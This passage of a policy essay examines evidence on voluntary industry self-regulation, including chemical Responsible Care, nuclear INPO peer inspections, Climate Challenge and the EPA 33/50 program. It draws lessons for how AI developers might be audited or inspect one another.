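| Members and non-members before adjustment | Members' air pollution per employee fell 11.8% a year, non-members' 2.6% | 1.59 accidents a year per 100 members' plants, 1.12 per 100 other plants |
| Estimated effect of membership, using instruments | 15.9% more pollution | 69.3% fewer accidents |

The unadjusted pollution figures come from the earlier version of the study and cover 1990 to 2000. In both columns, the unadjusted figures suggest the opposite of the final estimate. Without adjustment, members appear to have been cutting pollution quickly and running dangerous plants.

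To estimate the program's effect on accidents, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, used the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants as its instrument. Federal rules already forced companies to cut these pollutants, so a company that released a lot of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that this share has no other connection with accidents. If the equipment that companies installed to meet the federal rules also made their plants safer, the method would wrongly credit the program. In a presentation of the paper, they reply that such equipment burns or absorbs pollutants before they leave the plant, whereas safety depends on things like machine guards and pressure control.

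With this instrument, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants. If so, members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 without the program, almost four times the rate at other plants. Members did tend to work in more hazardous branches of the industry, but that is a very large difference to attribute to causes not recorded in the data.

The results for a narrower group of accidents give another reason for doubt. This group covers accidents caused by chemical leaks, fires, explosions and high pressure, or linked to violations that the program's codes covered. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership prevented 5.75 of them a year per 100 plants. But the full count includes every accident in this group, so the program can't have prevented 5.75 of these and only 2.99 in total. Both estimates were significant only at the 10% level,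 a weak standard, and both probably have wide margins of error. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

They also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program and estimated that the program prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Members' actual rate was 1.59, which implies a rate of about 2.25 without the program, or a reduction of roughly 30%. That is easier to believe than 69%, but the true reduction was larger if members' plants were more dangerous in ways that the data miss. The program probably prevented some accidents, but the studies leave the number very uncertain.

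### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference lies in who bears the harm. An accident destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and raises its insurance and legal costs. Barnett and King found that a company's share price fell by about 1% more than expected within five days of an accident, and by a further 2.6% if an employee died. Releasing a legal but toxic chemical mostly harms the company's neighbours, and many of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory were unregulated.

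This can't be the whole explanation, because a company that loses money from accidents has a reason to prevent them whether or not it joins a program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the program also drew senior managers' attention to safety, which they may neglect even when neglect is expensive. A chief executive who has to sign a report and face other chief executives is more likely to ask what is going wrong. Workers then have their own reason to cooperate, since they are the ones who get hurt.

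Preventing accidents can also cost less than cutting pollution. Managers can prevent many accidents by inspecting equipment more often and correcting mistakes sooner. To cut pollution substantially, a company usually has to redesign its production process or buy equipment to treat its waste, and the codes set no target that would have forced it to spend the money.

Members may instead have taken the accident codes more seriously because they had created the program in response to Bhopal. The results don't distinguish this explanation from the difference in costs, since either would produce fewer accidents and unchanged pollution. A program founded after a pollution scandal would be a better test.

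Like chemical companies, AI developers can cause some harms that drive customers away and others that fall mostly on strangers. The chemical industry's record suggests that a voluntary program without targets would do more to stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files than to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

### Who gained from the better reputation?

The large companies founded Responsible Care partly to stop one another's accidents from hurting them. Barnett and King tested whether it worked by studying 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared other companies' share prices over five days with what the overall stock market's movement would have predicted.

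Before Bhopal, a typical accident lowered the value of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the program, the typical loss was about 1.1%. After the program began, it was negligible.

Fading memory of Bhopal during the 1990s probably does not explain why accidents hurt other companies less after the program began. When Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their analysis, it explained nothing further. They also compared accidents at association members with accidents at other companies, allowing for anything that affected the whole industry in a given year. Before the program, an accident at a member hurt other companies more, by 1.16 percentage points, and this difference disappeared once the program began. A general loss of interest in chemical accidents would not explain why the change was concentrated in accidents at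 members.

When a member of Responsible Care had an accident, its competitors were better protected, and those in the program benefited no more than those outside it. A company could therefore free ride by staying out. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) used ten years of data to test why the program survived anyway. The evidence was consistent with companies taking part to maintain a benefit for the whole industry, rather than to obtain a reward reserved for members.

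Some members did report private rewards. Moffet and colleagues mention a company whose banks lowered its interest rates because it belonged to the program. But such rewards don't seem to have been common or valuable enough to show up in Lenox's results or in the share prices that Barnett and King studied.

Investors may have reacted more calmly because they believed, correctly, that members were becoming safer, so one accident no longer suggested that others would follow. Or the industry may have become better at reassuring people. Only the first explanation would suggest that members' conduct had improved. Barnett and King favour the second. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and ran a "war room" to send out information quickly after accidents. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier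 fears and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him.

Openness is valuable to people who live beside a chemical plant. But if reassurance protects an industry's reputation, its leaders can get much of what they want from a program without making the weakest members improve. King and Lenox compare chemical companies to fishermen who share a lake. The fishermen can't preserve their catch by persuading people that the lake is full of fish, but chemical companies can protect their shared reputation by changing what people think as well as what they release.

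So Dow's motive for organizing its rivals did not guarantee that they would improve. If the matching estimate for accidents is roughly right, investors had some reason to worry less about safety. No comparable evidence supports worrying less about members' pollution, and anyone who took membership as a sign of clean production was helping to shield members from scrutiny.

### Did outside certification help?

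King and Lenox argued that such a program needs outside monitoring and penalties for members who fall short. They contrasted Responsible Care with the peer inspections of nuclear operators, which were backed by a government regulator. Their results and other criticism put pressure on the association. It changed the program's leadership, reportedly disciplined some members, and introduced certification by independent auditors, which it made mandatory from 2005.

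In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested what auditing adds, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became mandatory with the change at non-members' plants, and used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to belong. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions, and this result held when they changed the assumptions behind the analysis.

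Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

The accident result is the less conclusive of the two, because serious accidents are rare. Li and colleagues had 10,315 observations, each covering one plant in one year. At the accident rate in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, a sample of that size would contain only about 115 to 165 accidents. Auditing could have prevented a useful number of accidents without a statistically clear effect. Emissions are easier to study, since every plant in the database reports them every year. Some companies may also have prepared for certification before 2005, which would make the change at that date look smaller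 than it was.

Even so, there are good reasons to think the audits changed little. An auditor of a management system checks whether a company has written a policy, set goals, trained its staff and kept records. A company whose plant releases the same amount of toxic waste every year may pass if its records are in order. The audits could expose members that had not adopted the codes at all, but the codes still did not say how clean a plant had to be.

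AI companies could face the same problem. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run every test in its safety framework even if the tests were too easy to reveal a danger. Anthropic's early tests of biological knowledge were too weak to establish how dangerous its models were, and an audit confirming that the company had run them would not have fixed this.

The law may also have narrowed the difference in accidents between members and non-members. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that Responsible Care had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress put into the Clean Air Act. Companies outside the program therefore had to do some of what its codes called for. When a law already requires the basic practices, a comparison between members and non-members will show a smaller effect from a voluntary program, even if the practices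 work well.

Moffet and colleagues describe a different kind of check, which began in Canada in 1994. Each company was checked by a team made up of industry experts, a representative of the association's outside advisory panel and a resident from near its plants. Local residents have a direct interest in what a plant releases, so they may ask questions that a hired auditor would not. The association asked one member to leave because it was not carrying out the required public outreach. But Canada's checks did not guarantee good conduct either. In a 1995 case, Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty imposed up to that point under the country's federal environmental laws.

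### The program today

Responsible Care had spread to 45 countries by 2000, though many national versions were weaker than Canada's. The US association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says in *Protecting the Environment* that all of its members publicly report their progress on a set of environmental measures, and that their plants released 6% less hazardous air pollution in 2023 than in 2017. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* also lists falls in emissions intensity of 39% for sulphur oxides and 14% for greenhouse gases.

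Public reporting of results improves on the private self-assessments of the 1990s because outsiders can see whether emissions are falling. But intensity usually means emissions relative to output, so a company that expands can lower its intensity while releasing more in total. The Council's figures also don't compare members with companies outside the program, and the data in the Vidovic et al. and Li et al. studies end in 2010. Members and non-members still report their toxic releases to the same government inventory, so researchers could repeat King and Lenox's comparison for the current program.

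## Why did nuclear operators accept inspection by one another?

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident cost billions of dollars in damage, cleanup and litigation. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends inspectors to every nuclear plant in the country, and many of the inspectors are on loan from other power companies. By the end of 1980, every American utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined. King and Lenox contrasted this program with Responsible Care.

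### Shared danger or a leader's example?

In March 1980 INPO's chairman, William Lee, explained its origins to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to the NRC's transcript of the meeting, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), Lee said that utilities had equated safety with obeying regulations, that the accident had proved them wrong, and that they now understood "our interdependence one with the other".

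*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) centres its history of the industry on this interdependence. Officials told Rees that before the accident, each utility behaved like an independent barony. Afterwards, they saw badly run utilities as a threat to all the others, because one more accident could turn the public and the government against every plant.

The law also gave operators a financial reason to care about one another's safety. As Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI, the Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor operator contribute to the compensation after a major accident at any reactor, so a utility could have to pay for a mistake made in another state.

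Common exposure explains INPO's founding better than any leader's example does. No single company seems to have led the way by adopting a practice that others copied. Lee recalled that the need for a new organization became clear to "many of us" within two months of the accident. The presidential commission that investigated the accident then told the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO's early board drew on private and publicly owned utilities from across the country. Individuals did matter, and INPO considered 107 candidates for president before choosing Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus.

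An accident at one chemical company could also hurt the others, yet after Bhopal the companies chose a program without inspections. So shared danger may explain why competitors organize, but not how much oversight they will accept.

Utilities could accept more inspection because safety cost them less. Most had regional monopolies, so a utility that spent heavily on training did not lose customers to one that spent nothing. State agencies set utilities' prices based on their costs, and after the accident the president urged those agencies to let utilities recover safety spending promptly. A utility in 1980 could therefore expect to avoid the losses that the lone adopter suffered in the worked example of two competing firms.

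### How an inspection works

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years. The commission's 2011 report describes the process:

1. INPO assembles a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third are employees of other utilities who join for that inspection only.
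2. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watches staff at work, tests operators in a simulator, and looks at maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant corrects its mistakes. INPO avoids checklists, which it thinks encourage people to tick boxes.
3. The team spends a week or two writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. The plant then has to say how it will fix each problem, and INPO follows up, sometimes arranging help from other utilities.
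4. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants received a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4.
5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
6. The utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, inspects the grades at INPO's office and charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight. None had tried, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly consider ending its coverage.

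Responsible Care also relied on pressure among chief executives, but they discussed reports that each company had written about itself, whereas nuclear executives hear the judgement of people who have spent two weeks in the plant. INPO can recruit such people because it pays salaries comparable to the industry's, which government agencies usually can't do. Its budget grew from $11 million in 1980 to $99 million in 2010, and members pay according to how many reactors they own.

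INPO shows the grades to few people outside the industry, and it removes the plant's name when it shares lessons with all its members. The NRC is a partial exception to this confidentiality, since INPO meets with it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized this conflict of interest.

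### What happened when a utility resisted?

The hardest test of INPO's authority was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and owned jointly with other utilities. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the chief executive they had found clear evidence of declining performance. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate found the managers defensive and privately raised his concerns with the two most senior executives. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 after a series of operator errors, and the agency's chairman met the chief executive that November. The company drew up two improvement plans, and INPO raised the grade to a 4.

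None of these warnings covered the worst problem in the control room, which was that operators were sleeping on duty. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric had assigned six General Electric engineers to the plant's shifts to help make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' conduct, and when that failed they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of the sleeping. According to the *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, an NRC inspector had seen an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, but the agency charged no violation.

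The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's chronology suggests INPO had a smaller role. The plant kept running for 15 months after INPO first gave it a 5, although INPO had warned the company repeatedly and the insurer had arranged in 1984 to receive a copy of every evaluation. By 2011 the commission could describe a 5 as a grade that triggers a shutdown, but it did not have that effect in 1985.

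INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO told the board's committee in August 1987 that the causes lay in the company's management, and that any improvements under the plan were unlikely to last. A panel of industry advisers agreed. The NRC's commissioners did not accept the company's case in September either. INPO then inspected the plant again and gave it another 5. At the meeting on the results of a further visit in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about these problems when he had just reorganized.

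In December INPO asked to read the company's interviews with its staff. The company refused at first, but agreed after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. The interviews made a stack of paper seven inches thick. Staff described an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep, and said that operators played video games and had rubber-band fights.

In a January 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He urged the board to hold senior managers accountable and bring in enough outsiders to change the company. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and several other top executives also lost their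 jobs.

The board could not easily dismiss INPO's diagnosis, because it came from people who ran nuclear plants themselves. But General Electric's engineers provided the decisive evidence, and the NRC applied the pressure. Every month the plant stayed closed cost its owners money. After 1988 other utilities had an example of what might follow a bad grade, so INPO probably needed less help to get its way.

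### Did the plants become safer?

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported the main INPO results that its chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission in 2010. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

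In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) examined the first part of this change more carefully. They studied 47 plants that were running by the start of 1976 and measured the risk that a running reactor would have to stop unexpectedly. Most unplanned stops began with a rapid emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment and can become more dangerous if a second fault occurs. The study adjusted for differences between plants and for how recently each had been refuelled or repaired.

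| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of operation between stops | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Risk of an unplanned stop, compared with 1976–79 | 100% | 80% | 51% |
| Unplanned stops from operator error, per year of operation | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Unplanned stops from equipment failure, per year of operation | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The last two rows follow from the number, length and causes of the operating periods in the study's data, without its adjustments.

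David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from plants that had performed badly before the accident. Some of those plants may have had bad luck in the 1970s and would have improved anyway. But the average risk fell by half, and no plant became significantly worse, so luck can't explain most of the change. The industry's weakest plants became safer, whereas the studies of Responsible Care could not show a similar improvement for pollution. Peach Bottom was one of the exceptions, as neither of its two reactors improved by a statistically significant amount.

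Unplanned stops are an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest estimated risk of such stops in 1976–79, about a quarter of the average. The same company also ran the reactor next door that melted down.

### Was INPO responsible?

Every operator joined INPO within about a year, so researchers cannot compare its members with American non-members. They can only look for other changes that happened at the same time, and there were several.

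The NRC is the most obvious rival explanation. In 1980 it introduced an action plan that emphasized redesigned control rooms and better training, and it began to inspect plants more often. In the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe. David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the safety efforts after the accident, but they measured only the improvement that followed, not how much of it the NRC or INPO caused. Most of the improvement came after 1985, when the NRC was closing plants and INPO was gaining authority, so the timing fits both explanations. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, who credits INPO with today's high standards and calls its process far more intrusive than the agency's own. Nieh has a reason to emphasize this, because he has cited the industry's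 strong safety culture to support plans to reduce the NRC's inspections.

Better equipment and growing experience must have helped too. But stops caused by operator error fell by about three quarters, while those caused by equipment failure fell by about 60%. This suggests that changes in training and conduct, INPO's speciality, were important. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold, and the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. The NRC was also demanding better training, so we can't tell from these figures how much each body contributed.

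Changes of ownership came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s. In the late 1990s many states stopped setting electricity prices, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale markets. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate these changes with a 10% improvement in the reactors' operating performance. Even if this is read as an increase in each reactor's output of 10 percentage points of capacity, the sales would account for only about 5 of the 28 points that the whole industry gained.

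The sales also provide evidence of how competition affects safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had expected the new owners to cut corners. Unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions all became less frequent, but the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008. Together, the two studies give no sign that competition made reactors less safe, and only weak evidence that it made them safer.

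Hausman (2014) explains why competition might improve safety. A running reactor earned large profits in the wholesale market, so its owner had a strong incentive to avoid any incident that would shut it down. That incentive depends on a regulator that will close an unsafe plant. It would also be weaker at a plant about to close for good, whose owner might skip repairs.

Operators also find INPO easier to accept because preventing shutdowns saves them money. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Members of Responsible Care similarly seem to have reduced accidents, which cost them money, but not pollution, which mostly harmed others. Nobody has tested whether INPO could make its members pay for a precaution that did not save them money.

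### What did the inspections miss?

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, one of the main barriers against a release of radiation. The plant had been a member of INPO for two decades. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have prevented the corrosion and had allowed the plant to postpone a shutdown for inspection. An NRC task force also blamed the owner and the wider industry. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants.

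One of INPO's main jobs was to collect and share such experience. The failure suggests a limit to inspection by colleagues, who tend to share assumptions about which dangers to look for. Only two similar cases of corrosion were known, both from 1987, and neither the industry nor the regulator expected a third. A plant can also run smoothly, and so score well on most of INPO's measures, while acid slowly weakens its reactor.

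Outsiders had little chance to notice such gaps. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations of 56 facilities with the NRC's and reported numerous disparities. The NRC's chairman, Selin, responded with a review of one facility, Davis-Besse. If both sets of evaluations had been public, engineers and journalists could have asked every year why the two organizations disagreed.

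INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), had wider gaps. Operators founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, to bring peer review to other countries. Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, was a member when a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of three reactors there in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant from day to day, and paid less attention to whether it could survive an extreme event. After the accident, WANO decided to review plants more often, with the aim of reviewing each one every four years, and added emergency preparedness and severe accidents to its reviews. Its members answer to many national regulators, so it can't rely on a single strong one as INPO did at Peach Bottom.

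### Will newcomers join?

INPO developed among utilities that already owned reactors. Dozens of new companies now want to build smaller or more novel ones. In April 2026 Camacho reported that nine companies were taking part in a US Department of Energy pilot program to have new reactors sustain a nuclear reaction by 4 July. Only one of the nine, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, three others said they might, and four did not say.

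This is early evidence of reluctance, and the companies could change their minds. Many of the new companies have only designs on paper, and INPO was already in talks or had signed confidentiality agreements with a dozen firms other than the reluctant ones in the pilot. Its program also includes eleven reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the companies in the pilot, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors.

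The newcomers still have weaker reasons to join than the utilities had in 1979. A utility with several reactors could lose decades of income if the public turned against nuclear power. A start-up with no working reactor is spending its investors' money against a deadline. Someone else's accident would hurt it too, as Fukushima ended hopes of a revival in American reactor building, but running out of time is the more immediate danger. Of the two groups, the incumbents have more to lose from the other's mistakes.

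INPO cannot inspect a company that stays out. The insurer may lead some companies to join, since INPO's practices help insurers decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The government could also require membership. The oil spill commission suggested a similar rule for offshore drilling, under which companies could have to join a safety institute to get access to public waters. The NRC is planning to reduce its own inspections, partly because the industry polices itself well. If the new companies stay outside INPO, that reasoning will not apply to the reactors with the least experienced operators.

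### Could AI companies inspect one another?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They turn these into five recommendations for industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary programs can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to new risks without overburdening the companies. INPO supports the point about expertise, since nuclear utilities, like AI developers, employ many of the people who best understand their technology. Governments struggle to match the salaries AI developers offer.

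*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI has far more uses, changes faster and is harder to detect, and that experts disagree more about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they help explain why a policy that worked in one field would fail in the other.

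For peer inspection, the most serious difference between nuclear operators and AI companies is rivalry. An engineer who inspects another utility's plant is supposed to take good ideas home. An engineer from one AI company inspecting another might take home the methods that give the other company its advantage. Regulators raised this worry about oil companies, whose drilling technology varies more than reactor designs do. INPO survived the move to competitive electricity markets, but electricity is the same whoever makes it, and running a reactor well does not take customers from other operators. AI companies could use independent inspectors instead, as some have begun to do with outside evaluators, but they would lose some of the expertise and most of the peer pressure.

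Inspectors also need to know what a safe operation looks like. INPO's inspectors examine a few familiar designs at fixed sites, whereas Anthropic could not establish from its tests how dangerous its own models were. But much of INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom was about management rather than reactor physics. Managers ignored bad news, nobody was accountable, and the company treated each new plan as proof that the problem was solved. Experienced inspectors could look for the same faults at an AI company even if they couldn't measure a model's abilities.

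Finally, AI developers in most countries do not need a licence that a regulator can suspend. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary American program that lacked such a threat, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. Amodei's proposed testing system would let the government block a dangerous release, which is closer to the NRC's role at Peach Bottom.

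A leading AI company can't create the shared fear that followed Three Mile Island, but it could offer to be inspected first. To copy INPO's terms, it would have to let its rivals' chief executives hear its grade and let the inspectors report serious problems to the government.

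## Do companies that join voluntary codes do what they promised?

Most voluntary programs have no inspectors like INPO's and no regulator that can close a plant. A company signs a pledge, usually reports on its own progress, and can leave when it likes. Researchers have studied what members of four environmental programs did under such terms. For two of the programs, economists also separated early joiners from later ones, which is the closest this research comes to testing whether followers copy a leader's conduct or only sign the same pledge.

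### Who cut emissions under Climate Challenge?

In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration looked into capping them with tradable permits. Electric utilities, which produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide, offered a voluntary program called Climate Challenge instead and negotiated its terms with the Department of Energy. Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported on it every year. The department reviewed the reports but did not penalize utilities for falling short.

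Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two helped design a voluntary program and joined it at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined between the end of 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, based on its size, its home state's politics and other traits. They then used those probabilities to explain each utility's emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

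| Group | Utilities | Tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour, compared with non-members | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 83 | 0.055 lower | No |
| Early joiners | 62 | 0.486 lower | Yes |
| Late joiners | 21 | 0.194 higher | No |

Early joiners tended to be among the largest sellers in their states and members of the industry's trade association. They spent more on dealing with regulators, and their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They had also invested more in air pollution equipment before the program began. Late joiners had invested less in such equipment than utilities that never joined, which is what adverse selection would produce.

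The late joiners had reasons to sign even if they cut no emissions. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the utility had not joined the program. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members' commitments already added up to 45% of the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992. A utility that joined after that could expect the program to look successful regardless of its own actions.

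The early joiners' example may therefore have pressured other companies to join, but not to reduce emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often recruited well-known companies to its voluntary programs first, hoping that others would follow. Delmas and Montes-Sancho warn that these followers may take part only symbolically and weaken the whole program.

### How far can the early-joiner result be trusted?

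The estimate for early joiners is too large to take literally. It implies that a utility emitting 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour, the national average in 1996, would emit only 0.204 by 2000. That is a 70% cut, yet the utilities in the sample made more than three-quarters of their electricity from fossil fuels. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a reduction of 14.1%, which matches 70% spread evenly over five years.

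Part of the gap may have existed before the program. The equation compares utilities' emission rates from 1996 onwards without adjusting for their rates before 1995. It adjusts for the share of electricity each utility made from fossil fuels, but doesn't separate coal from gas, which emits far less carbon dioxide. A utility that had always burned gas would therefore look as if it had improved.

The result for late joiners is also uncertain, because there were only 21 of them and the data can't rule out a cut of about a third. Many signed in 1997 or 1998, which left them little time to change how they generated power. The study gives good evidence that early and late joiners were different kinds of company, but weaker evidence that the program caused the early joiners to make large cuts. It gives no sign that joining late led to lower emissions.

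Sociologists often explain such differences by saying that the first adopters want the practice for its own sake, while later ones adopt it because others have. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a study of ISO 9000, a quality management standard, in which first movers outperformed second movers for this reason. But the early joiners in Climate Challenge were also the utilities under the most political pressure. If that pressure explains their conduct, a leader's example will have little effect on companies that don't face it.

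### Did the 33/50 program reduce toxic releases?

The EPA's 33/50 program is a better test, because plants had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory whether or not they took part. In 1991 the agency invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They received certificates and favourable publicity, but no company had its own target and any could drop out without penalty. The country reached the 50% goal a year early.

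The program did not cause all of that decline. Releases had already fallen by 29.5% by 1991, according to a conference draft by Bi and Khanna (2008), *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*. Governments were also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the other 15.

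Economists have disagreed about the rest for more than a decade. In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that chemical companies in the program cut their releases significantly more than others between 1989 and 1993. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found in 2006 that the program reduced releases in some industries but not in others. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna looked at a wider range of industries and concluded that the benefit disappeared once they allowed for general trends and for cuts that companies had made before the program started.

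All these studies treated a company as a single participant or assumed that all its plants took part. But the participating companies that Bi and Khanna identified owned more than 5,800 plants, only 1,033 of which had signed up themselves. Bi and Khanna therefore compared 12,463 individual plants. They estimated that a plant that released 109,000 pounds in 1990 would have cut its releases to 19,000 pounds by 1995 if it took part and to 39,000 if it did not. When they counted every plant of a member company as a participant, the estimated effect was about a sixth as large. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also found that participants cut their releases faster and that company-level data understated the difference.

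Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the voluntary program. They compared the 126 plants that signed up in their own name with the 1,908 that did not. Releases fell by 46.3% at the plants that signed up and 42.8% at the others. After adjusting for other differences, they found no reliable link between taking part and lower releases.

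This is not strong evidence that the program failed. Vidovic and Khanna's three main estimates all show lower releases at participating plants, by roughly 40% to 57%, but the margins of error are so wide that only the largest is statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out any changes a company made at all its plants because it joined. But they found no significant effect in a larger sample of 8,583 plants, which included companies outside the program. Bi and Khanna's result is also fragile, because it changed to a slight increase in releases when Vidovic and Khanna applied the same method to their own version of much the same data.

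Simple totals suggest a modest effect at most. In the larger sample, participating plants cut their releases by 50.9% between 1991 and 1995, and other plants cut theirs by 38.6%. Participants' releases were therefore about 20% lower than if they had matched the other plants' cuts, whereas Bi and Khanna's example implies about 50%. The 20% also includes any extra cuts that participants would have made without the program.

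### Early joiners or large polluters?

In their draft, Bi and Khanna also separated plants by when they joined. Those that took part from 1991 made large additional cuts, while those that joined later showed no significant improvement over the rest. This is the same pattern as in Climate Challenge, in a different industry and with better data on pollution.

But many of the companies that joined early were also large polluters. The EPA first wrote to the 600 companies with the highest releases, and 328 joined. It then wrote to about 5,400 others, and 819 joined. A later analysis of 8,670 plants, described by Penn State, found little average difference between participants and non-participants. Among participants, only major polluters cut their pollution more than plants outside the program did. These companies had the most to cut and drew the most attention when the government began publishing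 each plant's releases in 1989. So when a company joined may have mattered less than how closely outsiders were watching it.

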